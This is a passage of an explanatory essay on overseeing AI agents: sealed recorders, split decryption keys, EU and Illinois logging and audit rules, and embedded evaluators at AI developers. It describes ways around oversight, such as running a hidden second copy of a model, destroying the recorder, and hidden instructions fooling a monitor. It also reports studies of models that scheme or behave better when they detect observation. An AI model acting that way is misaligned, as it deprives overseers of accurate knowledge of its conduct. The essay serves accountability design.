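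An outsider who has promised secrecy could compare the memo with the client file in the firm's office, which is the most direct way to find a mistake that stays inside the firm. The model's developer has no contract with the firm and no reason to send anyone, so the firm would have to hire the outsider. At ten seconds per call, one day's calls would take about 56 hours to read, so the outsider could check only a sample. The firm would also decide which screens the outsider sees, and could end the arrangement after an awkward question.

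On a classified network, outside researchers with clearance may not be allowed to share their findings with their own employer. OpenAI's cleared researchers, for example, might see a misuse and be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearance.

### A sealed recorder

The remaining substitute is a recorder that the firm hosts but can't read or alter. It could work like this:

1. The recorder creates a signing key inside a tamper-resistant chip. An inspector keeps the matching public key for checking signatures.
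2. The firm connects the recorder at the tool gateway. If the recorder stops, the tools stop too.
3. The recorder numbers and signs each record, adds it to a hash chain with an entry at least every minute, and encrypts it so that only the inspector can read it.
4. If anyone opens the case, a switch erases the signing key. The inspector also fits a numbered seal, as nuclear inspectors do.
5. At each visit, the inspector checks the seal, the numbering and the hashes, then decrypts the records that the access rules allow.

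The recorder needs no internet connection and doesn't depend on the model, so it would work with a downloaded model and in an air-gapped room. Three months of the law firm's action records would take up about 2.5 gigabytes, so storage is not a problem. The Agent Flight Recorder prototype already does much of the recording in software.

The easiest way to avoid the recorder is to run a second copy of the model. Someone at the firm could copy the weights to another computer and run an agent there, and the inspector would still find a flawless log of the official agent. The bank statement would show any extra payments from the firm's account. Work on internal files is harder to discover, especially if the model is small enough to run on a laptop. A 400-billion-parameter model needs a large server, which is difficult to hide.

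The firm could also destroy the recorder and blame a fire. The inspector would know that records were missing but not what they contained. Storing a second encrypted copy in another building would prevent most such losses, and the firm still couldn't read the records. The inspector's decryption key then becomes a target, because a thief with the key and the copies could read years of client secrets. Splitting the key between the inspector and the firm would reduce that risk, but would also let the firm block an inspection by withholding its half.

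Even if nobody interferes with the recorder, an inspector who visits every three months might read about the £84,000 payment long after the supplier had spent the money, so the recorder can't replace a payment limit or a partner's approval.

On a classified network, the inspector would need clearance and the recorder would have to stay inside. Sending out a 64-character hash might be unacceptable, because even a string that short could carry a secret. An inspector from the same department could get in most easily, but might be the least willing to report what the recorder contained.

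## Deciding who may read the records

A sealed recorder keeps the law firm's partners out of their own log, but its inspector could read months of client secrets on each visit. The firm therefore needs rules about who may open which records. It should write them before anything goes wrong, because after the £84,000 payment everyone who asks for access, including the partner who set the limit, will have a stake in what the rules say.

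### Five parts of an access right

Suppose the firm's finance manager wants to know why the agent paid £84,000. The ground is the reason that entitles her to look, in this example that the payment doesn't match the agreed price. The scope is how much she may open, which should be only the task that produced the payment, not everything the agent did in September. Approval is someone else's consent, such as that of the partner responsible for compliance. Notice means telling the people whose information she will read, here the client in case 2291. The record of the access is a new log entry showing who opened what, when and on which ground.

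A reason for reading the records limits access only if someone can check whether it applies. "Security purposes" fits almost any request, but anyone can check whether a payment matched the agreed price.

Reading a file doesn't change it, so the system has to record each access separately. The program that decrypts the log should write the access entry first and show nothing if the write fails. The entry can go into the same hash chain as the payments, so that anyone who compares the chain with the outside witness's hashes can detect a later deletion. These measures don't prevent someone from copying the records by photographing the screen.

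The firm could start with the following rights. "Text" means prompts, documents and messages, as opposed to the short action records.

| Reader | Ground | Scope | Approval | Notice | Record of the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the partner who gave the instruction) | To check or dispute what the agent did | The partner's own tasks | None | None | Automatic entry |
| The firm's reviewers | An alert, a refused call or the random sample | Action records; text of the selected task | Compliance partner, for text | Staff and clients know in advance that reviews happen | Automatic entry, which someone outside the team checks monthly |
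| Developer | A fault or suspected misuse that the firm reports | Extracts that show the problem | Compliance partner and client | Client, beforehand | Copy of the extracts |
| Affected third party | A dispute about an action that affected it | Its own dealings with the agent | Compliance partner | Client in the case | Copy of what it received |
| Auditor | A scheduled audit | A sample, on the firm's premises | Two key holders, for text | Clients, in their contracts | List of auditors and of records they read |
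| Regulator | A written request with reasons | What the request specifies | Compliance partner; a judge where the law requires one | Client, unless the law forbids it | Request and reply |
| Court | An order | What the order covers | Judge | Client, in time to object | Order and list of documents |

The user's right to read the records is the easiest to overlook. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. J. Marsh can hardly challenge a payment made in Marsh's name without seeing its record.

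The supplier also has a claim to see how the two agents reached a price, but its access has to be narrow. The instructions to the firm's agent may contain the highest price the firm would have paid, and a supplier that learned this figure would use it in the next negotiation.

The firm sometimes has to delay notice of a review. If it suspects a partner of using the agent to read an opponent's email, telling the partner would ruin the review. The firm can allow a delay of, say, 60 days and have someone other than the investigator decide on any extension. Without a deadline, people tend to postpone notice until they forget about it.

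### A key that takes two people

An administrator who holds the only decryption key can ignore a written approval rule. The firm can enforce the rule by dividing the key, but if it cut the key in half, either side could block an inspection, as with the sealed recorder. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this by splitting the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it.

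The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 42. The software picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line y = 42 + 17x. The key is the height at which the line crosses x = 0. Each holder receives one other point on the line:

- Holder 1 gets the height at x = 1, which is 59.
- Holder 2 gets the height at x = 2, which is 76.
- Holder 3 gets the height at x = 3, which is 93.

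The software then erases the key and the slope. If holders 1 and 3 later agree to open the log, they calculate that the line rises by 93 − 59 = 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. Going back one step from 59 gives the key, 42. Holders 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, would get the same answer. Holder 1 alone has only one point, and a line through it can cross x = 0 at any height.

With ordinary whole numbers, a share can still give away information about the key. If holder 1 knows that the slope is positive, they can work out that the key is below 59. Real versions prevent this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which leaves every possible key equally likely.

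To estimate the benefit of the third share, assume that each holder has a 1% chance per year of leaking a share and a 1% chance of losing it, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone can open the log improperly | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the key | 1% | 1% |
| Two people have half each | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three people can open it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

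This arrangement depends heavily on the holders being independent of one another. Three partners who have lunch together every day are closer to one holder than to three, and so are three outsiders who store their shares with the same cloud provider.

Another weakness is that whoever combines the shares has the whole key. If that key opens the entire log, settling a dispute about one invoice exposes every client's records. It is better to give each task its own key. The recorder creates the key, encrypts the task's text with it, sends a share to each holder and erases the key. With 50,000 tasks a year and 32 bytes per share, a year's shares take up about 5 megabytes in total.

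### Opening one of the firm's files

The law firm could give one share to its compliance partner, one to an outside lawyer and one to a notary. The two outsiders can open a task's records without the firm, so the partners can't block an investigation into themselves. They could also do this without the firm's knowledge, so both should owe a professional duty of secrecy, and their contract should allow it only on a few grounds, such as a court order that the firm ignores. None of the three can waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential, because it belongs to the client.

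If the supplier insists that £84,000 was the agreed price, the firm could deal with its request for the records like this:

1. The compliance partner enters the request in the log, with its ground (a disputed invoice) and its scope (messages 1–23 of the negotiation and invoice 3306).
2. The outside lawyer checks that the scope fits the ground, and both release their shares for task 2291-17 only.
3. The outside lawyer reads the text on a machine that doesn't allow copying, and extracts the messages and the invoice.
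4. The supplier receives the extract. Both items came from the negotiation or from the supplier itself, so it learns no client secrets. The delivery note, the agent's instructions and its reasoning stay sealed.
5. The firm tells the client who read the file and what the supplier received.

Each holder also keeps a private note of every share they release. If the log shows one opening in September and the outside lawyer's notes show three, someone has tampered with the log or bypassed the procedure.

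Separate keys also help inside the firm, where two teams may act for clients whose interests conflict on condition that neither team reads the other's files. A single log of everything the agents read would put both sets of files in one place. Using a different key for each task keeps the text separate, but the action records still reveal case numbers and suppliers' names. A lawyer who sees a payment to a forensic accountant can guess a good deal about the other side's case, so the people who review action records should not belong to either team.

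Splitting the keys protects only the log. The original client files are still on the firm's server under whatever protection they had before.

### The EU's logging rules

In the EU, legislation will partly determine who may read the records of some systems. The AI Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that the law firm used to rank job applicants at a Dublin office very likely would be.

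The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A log could seem to comply with Article 12 but omit the approver's name, and then nobody could check whether the firm's £50,000 rule had been followed.

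Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Under Article 21, a provider must also give an authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request, and the authority must treat what it receives as confidential (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities in general, but has no equivalent sentence about deployers' logs.

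All three duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A developer that keeps no prompts under a zero data retention contract therefore has none to retain under Article 19 or produce under Article 21, and the Act doesn't require it to start collecting them. Its product must still be capable of logging, and whoever has the logs must keep them, which would normally be the law firm.

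The model's developer may not be the "provider" under the Act, which defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the firm builds its own applicant-ranking agent on a rented model, the firm is probably both provider and deployer, and has both retention duties.

This is a reasonable way to reconcile logging with ZDR, since a rule that forced every developer to hold its customers' text would end ZDR for high-risk uses. But it leaves the log with the party with the most reason to lose it. A deployer could also switch off logging and argue that it has no logs under its control. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider can include an instruction to keep logging on, and a deployer that ignores it breaks the law even if no log exists.

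Customer-held storage is harder to classify. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text is in the customer's cloud account while Anthropic's software scans it. A customer that holds the encryption keys and can refuse access seems to have control. If the developer could retrieve or delete the text without the customer's help, an authority would have a good argument that the developer had control too. The wording of these articles doesn't settle the question, so the firm's contract should name the party that answers a request.

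None of these duties applies yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in service on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The applicant-ranking agent could be exempt if the firm installed it in November 2027 and never changed it. Replacing its model might count as a significant change, and few firms would want to keep the same model for years.

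### What an authority has to show

The June text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) also gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. When it requests information, the AI Office must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It may also inspect premises and copy data. Where national law requires a judge to authorise entry, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

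The ground, scope and approval are therefore all specified, at least in outline. Notice is weaker, because the AI Office informs the company and the national authority, but the articles on its powers don't require it to tell the people whose data is in the log. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also ask the national market surveillance authority for documentation they need for their mandate, and that authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. A rejected applicant could complain to such a body without knowing that a log exists.

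The Act also sets detailed controls on police use of facial recognition on stored footage. A firm could copy their structure, although they cover the use of a system rather than the reading of a log. The police need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours, and each use must stay within what a specific criminal investigation strictly requires. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the use. They must also document every use in the case file and report annually. The 48-hour rule would suit the law firm's emergencies, when a payment is about to leave and the outside lawyer can't be reached.

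### Limits on keeping personal data

Data-protection law takes precedence over the six-month minimum. The main such law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. It also lets people request a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, have them erased. An agent's log contains plenty of personal data, such as J. Marsh's approvals, the names of the supplier's staff, and whatever the client files say about witnesses.

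For the law firm, this means giving each part of the log its own purpose and end date. The action records support the accounts, so the firm can keep them as long as it keeps the accounts. The full text helps people investigate mistakes, which easily justifies keeping it for 30 days. The text the firm planned to keep longer, including refused calls and a random 2% of tasks, also needs an end date, perhaps one year, because the possibility of wanting it someday isn't a purpose. If the agent were high-risk, the firm would have to check whether 30 days was enough. Article 12 covers relevant events and doesn't require logging every prompt, so six months of detailed action records might satisfy it.

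The firm can erase text from a log that nobody can change without detection, as long as the chain contains only a hash of the text. It can delete the text or destroy the key needed to read it, and the chain will still pass every check. If the key is split into three shares, destroying two is enough, because the third is useless alone. The firm must also delete the random number that the recorder added before hashing, or someone could still test guesses at a short text, such as a name, against the hash.

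### Illinois and the auditor's access

Illinois law sets out the rights of one reader, the independent auditor, in unusual detail. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require such audits. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three states' laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard on transparency.

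The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report has to name the people who took part and describe the information they reviewed, so it also serves as a record of the access.

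The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy, and they can request access only to a redacted version. A regulator who suspects that the developer has redacted something important would have to use other powers to see it.

The audit wouldn't help anyone trace the £84,000 payment. It covers whether a developer follows the Act's rules on its own safety framework for catastrophic risks, and a developer can't show an auditor customer logs that it doesn't hold. An auditor could perhaps check something that matters to the law firm, such as whether the developer's scanning software sends back only alerts, but only if the framework relies on that software. The firm can still apply the conditions on copying to its own auditor, but it should be more careful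 about adopting the rule that lets the audited company choose its auditor.

### A court can stop deletion

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because the company had never held their data.

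An order to preserve records is not an order to hand them over, but courts order evidence preserved because somebody may later ask for it. Most of the people whose chats the order covered had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The law firm could end up in the same position despite its own ZDR contract. If its supplier uses OpenAI on standard terms, the firm's side of a negotiation is in OpenAI's logs, and a similar order could require OpenAI to keep it because of a dispute between two companies the firm has never dealt with.

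Moving the log to the customer may not keep it from litigants. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a litigant suing the developer could obtain logs from a customer's servers. A litigant suing the customer can certainly ask for them. Split keys don't prevent disclosure, since a court can order the holders to produce their shares, but they make it hard for anyone to hand over the log secretly.

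A court can demand any text the firm still has, so deleting records after 30 days is the firm's best protection, provided it does this routinely. Once the firm expects a lawsuit over the £84,000, it must keep anything relevant, and a partner who still lets the deletion run may be destroying evidence. The firm therefore needs to be able to suspend deletion for one task without suspending it for the others.

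### Does logging create surveillance?

Critics of detailed logging can fairly object that a log of what agents do also records what people do. It shows when Marsh starts work, which instructions Marsh had to repeat, and how often Marsh approved something in under three seconds. A firm that introduced the log to trace payments could soon use it in appraisals. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but informing workers doesn't give them the power to refuse.

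The objection gets stronger as fewer companies hold more of the logs. A developer that stored the text of both sides of a price negotiation would know the most the buyer would pay and the least the supplier would accept. A few companies with such records from thousands of businesses would know more about an economy than anyone taking part in it, and a government that wanted the records would have to approach only those companies. The 2025 order affected an enormous number of users because one company held all their chats.

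Sealing the logs and allowing them to be opened only on narrow grounds solves part of this problem. Nobody can browse the text out of curiosity, appraisals are not grounds for opening it, and a manager who wants to read Marsh's prompts has to persuade a second person and leave a record. If every firm keeps its own log and sends out only hashes, there is no central collection to misuse. Such a log would be better protected than the emails and accounts that most firms already store under a single administrator's password.

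The action records remain a weak point. The firm can't seal them completely, because someone has to read them for the log to be useful, and that reader could infer a planned merger from names, times and amounts alone. The firm can still limit who sees the records and remove details a reviewer doesn't need.

The legal grounds for reading the records can also widen later. A law passed in 2030 might let tax or immigration authorities read a log that the firm created in 2026 to resolve payment disputes, and the split key would decrypt it just as well for that purpose. Deleting records early protects against this better than encryption does, but the firm can't do that with records it has to keep with its accounts.

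Small firms may struggle to pay outside key holders, and many would probably buy the whole service from a large cloud company. That would recreate the concentration that local logs were supposed to avoid, unless the cloud company holds at most one of the three key shares.

Clients could watch for this kind of drift if the firm published how often anyone opened the sealed text each year, and on what grounds. Twenty openings for disputed payments would be unremarkable for a firm with 50,000 tasks a year. If the figure rose to 2,000, mostly under "internal review", clients would have good reason to ask what the firm was using the log for.

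## Placing outside observers

The measures described so far help the law firm find out what its agent did. A log can show how the firm overpaid the document company by £36,000, but the firm won't get the money back if the company has gone bankrupt by the time anyone opens the log. An observer could have held the payment. Observers cost far more than logs and see more secrets, so the firm should use one only where a log isn't enough.

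The case for an outside observer is clearest when the harm can't be undone, such as when an email reveals a client's secret to the other side. No simple rule can recognise such a secret, so someone has to read the email before it is sent.

The volume of text is another reason to have observers work beside the people running the system. One day of the firm's log would take a person about 56 hours to read, and a developer's training run can produce far more text. Observers who work beside these people can ask them what has been going wrong lately and start there.

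An outside observer also helps when whoever writes the log would gain from falsifying it. A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when written, or that a second agent is running on another machine, but a visiting observer might notice that machine. A developer has a similar conflict of interest when it assesses the risks of a model it wants to sell. A log is enough for errors that are easy to correct later, such as a wrong figure in a memo.

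### Seeing, questioning, publishing and stopping

An observer must at least be able to see what the agent does. At the law firm, this might mean a screen that shows each payment order with the invoice behind it. But the firm decides what appears on the screen, and the observer can't tell what is missing.

The power to question staff partly fixes this, because a clerk may mention that urgent payments go through a different account. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says of staff interviews, "They tell you what you're missing." Staff talk more freely if their manager isn't in the room and can't punish them afterwards.

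An observer who can publish has some leverage over a firm that ignores a warning. If the observer can't publish, the findings reach only people who have a reason to suppress them.

The strongest power an outside observer can have is to stop the work, and it is the only one that prevents harm directly. It is also the easiest to misuse, since an observer who halts every payment can ruin the firm. The firm could limit this power to a 24-hour hold, after which a partner decides whether the work resumes, and the log records the partner's name.

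### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Evaluators and companies then argued over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

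Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

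The fear of leaks has some basis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. A week later, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

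Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Within METR, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when a question really depends on it.

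Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** the evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
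- **Second tier:** the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** the evaluator has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. The tiers let a company gradually build trust in an evaluator, but they also give a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first report.

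METR had criticised Anthropic before the company gave it an office. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. Since its team moved in, METR has published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, on 20 October and 5 November.

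### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme divides the work among four organisations under protocols that cover scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research has the broadest question, whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether anyone would notice. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

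METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. A second METR assessment, of the software that monitors OpenAI's agents, is still under negotiation. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish findings, but its role is closer to a contractor's than an observer's.

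Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are a useful model for anyone drafting such an agreement:

- For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs.
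- They can request more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions.
- OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.
- Disputes go first to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.
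- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, but the committee receives the full report.

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most damaging term. Only OpenAI's staff use these models, so outsiders can't test them, and the public will learn nothing about them from Transluce.

The table compares the powers in the reported terms.

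| Power | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Question staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Researchers who can give context |
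| Publish | Yes, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and nothing on unreleased models |
| Stop the work | None | None | None |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from presenting gossip as fact, but an employee who reports a problem has to assume the company will hear about it.

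Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like". Boise State Public Radio reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, who accuses the company of quietly abandoning its September promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Amodei put that task first in his September proposal for embedded evaluators.

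### Can six people cover a laboratory?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. A rough calculation supports him. If each of the six did nothing but read transcripts for 1,680 hours a year, at ten minutes per transcript, together they could read about 60,000 a year, and the law firm's agents alone carry out 50,000 tasks.

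However, some questions don't require much reading. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported in October. A single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Two people can also judge whether a 30-page risk argument is coherent. Six people are far too few to certify that nothing bad happened in a laboratory, but they are enough to test particular claims the laboratory makes.

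Krell would rather have the arrangement than not, and calls it a pilot. It could grow, and money isn't the immediate obstacle, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Krell would judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Another test would be whether the evaluators can choose what to examine next without asking permission.

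### Reaching customers' private channels

METR's six staff could not have seen the £84,000 payment. Their access excludes customer data, and under zero data retention Anthropic would have no prompts to show them anyway. An observer inside the developer can examine how a model was trained and how it behaves when the developer's own staff use it. With enough access, the observer could also check whether the scanning software sends back only alerts. But the observer cannot see the law firm's sessions, which are on the customer's side, as are most of the unobservable channels in which customers' agents act.

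The most direct solution is to put an observer at the law firm. The observer can't read everything and doesn't need to. If ten payments a day are above £50,000 and each needs an independent release, the work would take a little over three hours a day, allowing 20 minutes to compare each invoice with the negotiation. Because the observer would see client secrets, they would need a duty of confidentiality and the clients' consent. A bank or a ministry could realistically hire an observer, but a small firm probably couldn't.

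An automated observer is much cheaper. A second model reads what the agent has done and holds any payment that doesn't fit that record. If reading a million tokens costs £1, and each task ends in one payment, when the conversation contains about 100,000 tokens, checking 200 payments a day costs £20. Checking before all 20,000 tool calls would cost about £1,000, because the model would have to read the conversation so far each time.

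The automated observer can make the same mistake as the agent, especially if both use the same model, and an instruction hidden in an invoice may fool both. It is an outside observer only if the firm cannot switch it off. An insurer, for instance, could control its settings instead and receive a count of held payments without any client text.

The cheapest alternative is to have an auditor visit every few months and open a random sample of the sealed log. The auditor can't stop anything, but can find misuse by the firm itself, as long as the firm doesn't pick the sample. To prevent that, the firm gives an outside witness the log's Merkle root before the auditor draws random session numbers. The firm then has to produce those sessions, with hashes proving that they belong to the log it committed to.

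The law firm would probably get the best value from an automated observer that can hold payments, combined with a yearly audit. The audit should include payments the observer approved, since otherwise nobody would notice if it approved everything.

### What a sample can find

Suppose the log holds 100,000 sessions, about two years of the law firm's tasks, and ten of them involve serious misuse. The auditor reads 1,000, chosen at random. Each bad session has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The auditor therefore has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one, even if they recognise every bad session they read.

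| Sessions read | Chance of finding at least one of ten | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 167 hours |
| 5,000 | 40% | 833 hours |
| 10,000 | 65% | 1,667 hours |
| 26,000 | 95% | 4,333 hours |

A clean sample of 1,000 sessions rules out widespread misuse. If 300 of the 100,000 sessions were bad, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor's report should therefore give this limit, "probably fewer than 300", instead of declaring that the firm's agents behave properly.

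Reading flagged sessions instead of a random sample makes an auditor much more likely to find a bad one. Suppose a crude scanner flags 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions and has a 30% chance of flagging each of the ten bad ones. An auditor who reads all the flagged sessions has a 97% chance of finding at least one bad session, for the same 167 hours of work. This assumes that the scanner's misses are independent. If all ten bad sessions use a trick that the scanner can't detect, it will miss them all, so the auditor should reserve some time for unflagged sessions.

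### Agents that notice the observer

Observation is less reliable if an agent behaves differently when it is watched, and test results suggest that it may. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training against such behaviour cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warns that models may also have got better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

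In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use, because a model that can might pass every test and still sabotage real work.

An audit could be badly distorted if the agent behaves better when it sees signs of an observer. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of sessions when it sees no such signs, and in 0.05% when it does. An auditor who announces a visit and then reads 1,000 sessions from that week has a 61% chance of finding no violations. If the agent hadn't known about the visit, the auditor would expect to find about ten, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 23,000.

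The law firm's agent reads email, so a message about Tuesday's audit is enough to warn it. A special test account or an "audit mode" setting would also reveal the audit. The firm should tell its staff and clients that someone may read any session, but keep the audit dates and which sessions will be read out of every system the agent can open. Sampling a sealed log keeps these details from the agent automatically, because the recorder handles every session the same way and the auditor chooses which ones to read only afterwards.

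A live observer should watch continuously or at random moments, through the same gateway that handles every call. If the agent behaves well because it can't tell when anyone is watching, the firm gets the good behaviour it wanted for as long as the observation continues. For the same reason, developers' records of ordinary internal use are better evidence than staged tests. Apollo's claim about models' behaviour during internal use may therefore be the most informative of its four claims.

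### What a mandate would have to settle

All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord contains no rules on how to carry it out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that ends an evaluator's access would break a promise, but the accord gives the evaluator no legal way to regain access.

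A law would first have to settle who chooses the observer. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own, and even the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 leave the choice to the developer. Personal ties are another problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant that close to a client would have to withdraw. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and let the company object only on grounds such as a conflict of interest.

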